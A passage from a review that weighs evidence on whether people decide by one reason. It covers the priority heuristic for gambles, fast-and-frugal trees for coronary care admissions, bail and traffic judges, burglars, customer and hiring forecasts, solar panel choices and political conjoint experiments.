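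Centaur can also simulate participants' choices. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran AutoCog on such choices for 25 rounds, then tested the resulting theories on the ten human studies with graded ratings. The best theory did almost as well as those AutoCog had found with people. It was off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for TTB and 40 for tallying. In this theory, a person checks cues in order of validity and is more likely to stop at a cue on which the options differ by a relatively large amount. If no cue ends the search, the person decides by a weighted sum. The theory thus combines TTB's search with WADD's decision rule, much as Lee and Cummins's model does. The researchers compared it only with TTB and tallying, not with ordinary WADD, which is the stronger rival when ratings are graded and visible.

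### The priority heuristic

The longest argument over whether a one-reason rule describes the process behind people's choices concerns gambles. In 2006, Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic for choices between two gambles with two outcomes each. When neither gamble can lose money, the person compares up to three reasons in a fixed order:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
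2. Otherwise compare the chances of the minimum gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Unlike take-the-best for gambles, the priority heuristic starts with the worst payoff instead of the most probable outcome, and it ignores small differences. The following problems come from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and value each additional gain less than the last.

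| Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Deciding reason | The rule picks | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain | Minimum gain | Gamble 2 | Gamble 2 (80%) |
| 45% chance of $6,000 | 90% chance of $3,000 | Chance of the minimum | Gamble 2 | Gamble 2 (86%) |
| 0.1% chance of $6,000 | 0.2% chance of $3,000 | Maximum gain | Gamble 1 | Gamble 1 (73%) |

In the last two problems, Gamble 2 is twice as likely to pay as Gamble 1 and pays half as much. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice between gambles, a person who prefers Gamble 2 in one problem should prefer it in the other. The priority heuristic reproduces the reversal without multiplying anything. It predicted the majority choice in all of Kahneman and Tversky's one-stage problems. Across 260 problems from four data sets, it predicted the majority choice more often than cumulative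 prospect theory, two other modifications of expected utility theory and ten other simple rules. Brandstätter and colleagues also found that people took longer to choose when the rule needed three reasons rather than one.

Critics published three replies in 2008. Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang showed that the rule fails on many easy choices that researchers seldom test. Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or a 99% chance of $1,000. The minimum gains differ by $100, a tenth of the largest gain, so the rule picks the certain $100, which few people would choose.

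Michael Birnbaum objected that Brandstätter and colleagues had tested cumulative prospect theory with parameter values estimated from other data. When he estimated the values from the data being tested, cumulative prospect theory and his own weighting model did as well as the priority heuristic on some data sets and better on the rest. He also reported new tests of the whole family of rules that go through reasons in order and skip small differences, and people's choices departed systematically from what those rules predict.

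Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen argued that claims about how people decide need evidence about the decision process, so they recorded which payoffs and probabilities people opened on a screen. People moved mostly between a payoff and its probability, as they would if they were weighing one by the other. Someone using the priority heuristic would instead compare the same reason across the two gambles.

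Brandstätter and colleagues replied that every strategy does well on some problems and badly on others. They argued that people first check for an easy answer, such as one gamble being plainly better, and use the priority heuristic only when the choice is hard. They also objected that Birnbaum had fitted rival theories to the same data that the priority heuristic had to predict in advance. Both sides have a point, because a flexible theory is at a disadvantage when its parameters come from other data and at an advantage when they are fitted to the data being tested. But limiting the heuristic to hard choices makes it harder to test, because researchers must now specify beforehand which choices are hard.

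Another experiment varied how many of the reasons that the rule ignores agreed with its choice. People's choices and decision times depended heavily on that number. The number would have made no difference if people had stopped at one reason, so this is the most direct evidence against the rule as a description of how people decide.

Evidence against the priority heuristic does not show that people multiply payoffs by probabilities. In 2013, Yin Su and colleagues compared people's eye movements when they chose between gambles with their eye movements when they deliberately calculated. The eye movements were similar when people chose a gamble they would play many times, but differed when they would play it only once.

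## Professionals, managers and survey respondents

Most people in the experiments so far made choices in invented tasks for small rewards. Studies of doctors, judges and managers making real decisions bear on whether people outside the laboratory decide by one reason, and whether they would do worse if they weighed more reasons. Records of past decisions can help answer the first question, but only records of outcomes can answer the second, and many studies have none.

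### Sending heart patients to coronary care

Doctors who admit a patient with chest pain have to choose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, studied this choice at a 100-bed rural hospital. In November 1987, Green told the hospital's residents (doctors in training) about the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a formula that calculates the probability of acute heart disease from seven yes/no findings. For a year from July 1988, the researchers gave the residents cards with these probabilities in alternate weeks.

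The cards made no difference. Residents sent 57% of patients to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them. But their decisions had already changed after the 1987 talk, before they had any cards.

| Period | Patients | Sent to coronary care | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% | 22% |
| January to June 1988 | 50 | 56% | 24% |
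| July 1988 to June 1989 (cards) | 89 | 54% | 17% |
| July to December 1989 | 45 | 64% | 18% |

During the year with the cards, the residents sent 13 of the 15 patients with heart attacks to coronary care and kept out 39 of the 74 patients without heart attacks. In the first period, they had kept out at most 11 of 84 such patients. After the talk, they were as accurate as the formula at its best cutoff.

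Green and Mehr thought that the residents had learned which findings to look at. In interviews, the residents could not recall the probabilities on the cards but could name the findings behind them. To check whether a simple rule could explain such good results, the researchers calculated how two rules would have performed. One was tallying, which sends a patient to coronary care if more than two of the seven findings are present. They called the other "take the best". It asks up to three questions:

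1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat trace? If so, choose coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, choose an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, is any other finding present? If so, choose coronary care, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

Both rules were as accurate as the formula. Psychologists now call the second kind a fast-and-frugal tree. *Active learning with human heuristics* defines it as a few questions, often three, each asked once and separately. At least one answer to every question ends the search, and either answer to the last question does.

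A fast-and-frugal tree sorts single cases, while TTB compares two options, but the methods are closely related. Using the tree gives the same decisions as using TTB to compare each real patient with an imaginary one who has no ST change, chest pain as the main complaint and one other finding. The real patient is sent to coronary care unless TTB ranks the imaginary patient higher.

Nobody taught the residents this tree or tested whether they used it. *The power of simplicity* nevertheless says the two researchers "developed and implemented" it to replace the formula. The 1997 article contains only the calculation, which the researchers made after the fact from at most 59 heart attacks. Hagen's (1997) editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, credits the improvement partly to informal feedback the residents received over several months. Green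 and Mehr also acknowledge that they could not rule out every other explanation.

Even if the tree had matched every decision the residents made, that would not have shown that the residents stopped at one reason. Suppose a doctor gives a weight of 2 to an ST change, 1 to chest pain and 1 to the presence of another finding, then chooses coronary care for every patient who scores at least 2. These weights are compensatory, because the last two together equal the first. Yet this doctor would make the same decision for every possible patient as a doctor who uses the tree.

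### Judges and magistrates

English courts decide whether to release a defendant awaiting trial unconditionally, release them with conditions or keep them in custody. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami (2003) compared two models of these decisions in two courts. One model weighed and combined the relevant facts, as the principles of due process require. The other was the matching heuristic, a kind of fast-and-frugal tree.

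To apply the matching heuristic, a researcher first finds each cue's critical value, the one that goes with harsh decisions, and ranks the cues by how often that value led to a harsh decision. The model then checks up to k cues in order. It predicts a harsh decision as soon as it finds a critical value, and a lenient one if it finds none. The researcher chooses the k that best fits the past decisions.

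The matching heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts. Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck", because they followed what the police, the prosecution or an earlier bench had decided.

Dhami found that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. If they had been, a model with one cue could also fit a judge who weighs many facts. For example, if the prosecution weighs the charges and the defendant's record before opposing bail, a judge who weighs the same facts will usually agree with the prosecution. Dhami's finding makes it less likely that the judges were weighing facts in this way, at least for the characteristics on record.

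The model's success also provides little evidence about the order in which judges consider the cues. The model predicts a harsh decision if any of the k cues has a critical value, so the order affects only which cues are among the k. A judge who reads all k cues and is harsh if at least one has a critical value makes the same decisions as a judge who stops at the first critical value. The bail records therefore support the claim that a few cues mattered, but not the claim that judges stopped looking once they found a reason to be harsh.

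Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair because the number of cues could be adjusted for the matching heuristic, while the weighing model had to use all of them. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, let the number vary for both models. They collected 639 cases from two traffic judges in Israel, 351 from one and 288 from the other. They combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one measure of severity, which they split at the median. They then fitted the models to half of the cases and predicted the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

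With Dhami's settings, the matching heuristic did significantly worse than weighing, partly because of how it chose the critical values. Suppose judges harshly punish 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women. Dhami's version takes "male" as the critical value because more men received harsh punishments, although women received them at a higher rate. When Leiser and Schatzberg used rates instead, the two models fitted about equally well, and weighing had a slight, nonsignificant lead. The matching heuristic needed fewer than two cues on average, while the weighing model needed six to nine.

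Neither model fitted well. The matching heuristic predicted about 60% of the sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not use the defence pleas or the defendants' economic status, which were also in the files.

Some of the unpredictability comes from decision makers' own inconsistency. According to *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions*, people in England and Wales who decided the same bail case twice, a few moments apart, were only moderately consistent, scoring .60 to .69 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If harsh and lenient decisions are equally common, they made the same decision 80% to 85% of the time. If the inconsistencies are also random slips, even a perfect description of how someone decides would predict only about 90% of their decisions.

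None of this research can show whether the judges would do worse if they weighed more cues, because there is no agreed measure of a good sentence. With bail, a researcher can find out whether released defendants returned to court, but not what the detained ones would have done. A cue can also predict a judge's decisions without being a good reason for them. For one of the traffic judges, the most predictive cue was that the defendant was Arab and absent from court. That judge gave 89% of such defendants an above-median punishment.

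### Burglars and police officers

In 2009, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Dhami asked experienced burglars, police officers and graduate students which of two homes was more likely to be burgled, based on eight cues such as the home's location. TTB best predicted the choices of the burglars and police officers, while WADD best predicted the students' choices. The burglars and police officers considered different cues important, and the police officers' views were closer to the students'. People can therefore use the same strategy but rank the cues differently, and TTB with a poor cue order may be worse than weighing the cues. The study tested how well each strategy predicted people's choices, so it did not show which group judged the homes best.

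In *Simply criminal*, Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011) showed 40 burglars 20 photographs of homes and asked whether anyone was in. The researchers knew the correct answers, and the burglars did better than chance. The matching heuristic predicted the burglars' answers better than a model that weighed and added the cues. The cue the burglars relied on most, a vehicle outside, was also the best guide to whether someone was at home. This does not establish that using more cues would have made them less accurate.

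### Customers and job applicants

Companies usually learn eventually whether a customer came back or a new employee did well, so business data are better suited to testing whether weighing more information would help.

Many managers count a customer as lost after a fixed period without a purchase, such as nine months. In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested this one-cue rule against the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates the chance that a customer is still active from the number and timing of past purchases. For a clothing retailer, the rule classified 83% of customers correctly and the model 75%. For an airline, the figures were 77% and 74%, and for an online music shop both figures were 77%. The model was better at predicting the total number of purchases by all customers.

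Later results were less favourable to simple rules. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* covers predicting how often a customer will buy, who will stay active, who will be among the best customers and when someone will buy next. It concludes that forecasts based on the Pareto/NBD model outperform the simple rules. Huang (2012), in *To model, or not to model*, simulated the task of picking out the best future customers and found that forecasters usually cannot do this accurately, which leaves a more elaborate method little room to improve on a simple one.

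Managers use such rules. Persson and Ryals (2014), in *Making customer relationship decisions*, found that managers in the leading Nordic retail banks often gave rules of thumb more weight than the customer-value figures in the banks' own systems. Tests of forecasts give no single answer on whether the banks lose money this way.

Shenghua Luan, Jochen Reb and Gigerenzer (2019) applied a version of TTB called Δ-inference (delta-inference) to hiring. Like the lexicographic semi-order for gambles, it treats two applicants as tied on a cue unless their scores differ by more than a set amount, Δ. Using data on 236 applicants to an airline, the researchers compared how well Δ-inference and logistic regression predicted which of two applicants would perform better. Δ-inference was more accurate and required looking up fewer than half of the cues.

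They then compared the two methods in 1,728 simulated environments to find out when the simple rule does better, since the result at one airline could have been luck. The airline data measure only the methods' accuracy, not how the company chose its staff. In a separate experiment, people adapted their strategies to the task, and those with more experience of selecting staff adapted more.

### Solar panels

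Choices that depend on taste have no outcome to check against. Johnson and Reimer (2024), in *Democrats and Republicans choose solar panels in very similar ways*, asked 363 Americans to accept or reject 48 offers of solar panels for houses with different prices, savings and battery backup. Each person also ranked the attributes and rated their importance. The researchers used these rankings and ratings, not the choices, to work out each strategy's predictions for that person. They counted someone as a user of a strategy if it predicted at least 75% of their choices.

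| Strategy | Average share of choices predicted | People counted as users |
|---|---|---|
| TTB | 64% | 102 (28%) |
| WADD | 65% | 93 (26%) |
| Tallying | 62% | 59 (16%) |
| None of these | | 201 (55%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many people fitted several strategies. Among the 102 people who fitted take-the-best, 82 had ranked a question of money first.

That number may be too high because the researchers coded upfront cost as 0 for every solar offer and 1 for ordinary electricity. TTB therefore predicts that anyone who ranked upfront cost first will reject all 48 offers. Someone who rejects every offer because they dislike solar panels for any other reason would fit this prediction perfectly.

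The people who fitted no strategy gave more importance to features of the house, such as its size and age. Many participants also wrote that they had considered the local weather or how the panels would look, which none of the models included. Some of the 201 may therefore have used TTB or WADD with attributes the researchers left out.

### Candidates, immigrants and climate policies

Political scientists often use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two invented profiles whose attributes the researcher varies at random. The random variation keeps any attribute from standing in for the others, the way the prosecution's request may in bail records. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, ran such an experiment with 1,964 American adults. Each person made 30 choices between immigrants, 30 between candidates in a Senate primary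 and 30 between climate policies. Each profile had six attributes with two possible values each.

Some people saw only pairs of profiles that differed on all six attributes, while the rest saw pairs that matched on one to three. A statistical model estimated each person's preferences and most likely strategy from their choices. The table gives the average shares over the three topics.

| Strategy | Profiles differ on every attribute | Profiles match on one to three attributes |
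|---|---|---|
| TTB | 53.7% | 44.6% |
| WADD | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Tallying | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Random choice | 2.2% | 2.2% |

In a second experiment with 1,798 people, take-the-best was less common when participants had to rate each profile before choosing. Some people weighed more attributes, while others apparently lost interest and chose at random.

Banavar and Bansak tested their model on simulated people whose strategies they knew. It classified most of those who chose at random as using tallying, so the true share of people who choose at random is probably higher than 2%. It also classified people who used WADD with noncompensatory weights as using TTB. The 53.7% classified as using TTB therefore includes everyone whose choices follow a single dominant attribute, whether or not they read the others.

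Their reply draws on response times. People classified as using TTB decided faster than those classified as using tallying, who were faster than those using WADD. When the profiles matched on some attributes, only the TTB group slowed down. This is expected if TTB users look for the first attribute that differs between the profiles, while the other groups always read every attribute. It is good evidence that many of these people consulted few attributes. Atun and colleagues found no such difference in speed, but their job-candidate task, unlike this one, showed people numbers and weights.

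The model classified between 67% and 76% of people as changing strategy from one topic to another. Some of these changes are probably misclassifications. In the simulations, the model correctly classified only 81% of take-the-best users who made errors on a fifth of their choices. If its misclassifications on the three topics are independent, someone who uses take-the-best throughout and makes errors this often has only about a 53% chance of being classified correctly on all three.

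Whether these people would choose better by weighing more attributes depends on what they want. When Banavar and Bansak asked people how much each attribute mattered, the answers were more even than the weights implied by their choices, which were often close to zero for most attributes and very high for one. If the stated weights are accurate, one-reason voters are ignoring things they care about. But people may instead be poor at reporting what drives their choices, which is how Banavar and Bansak interpret the difference.
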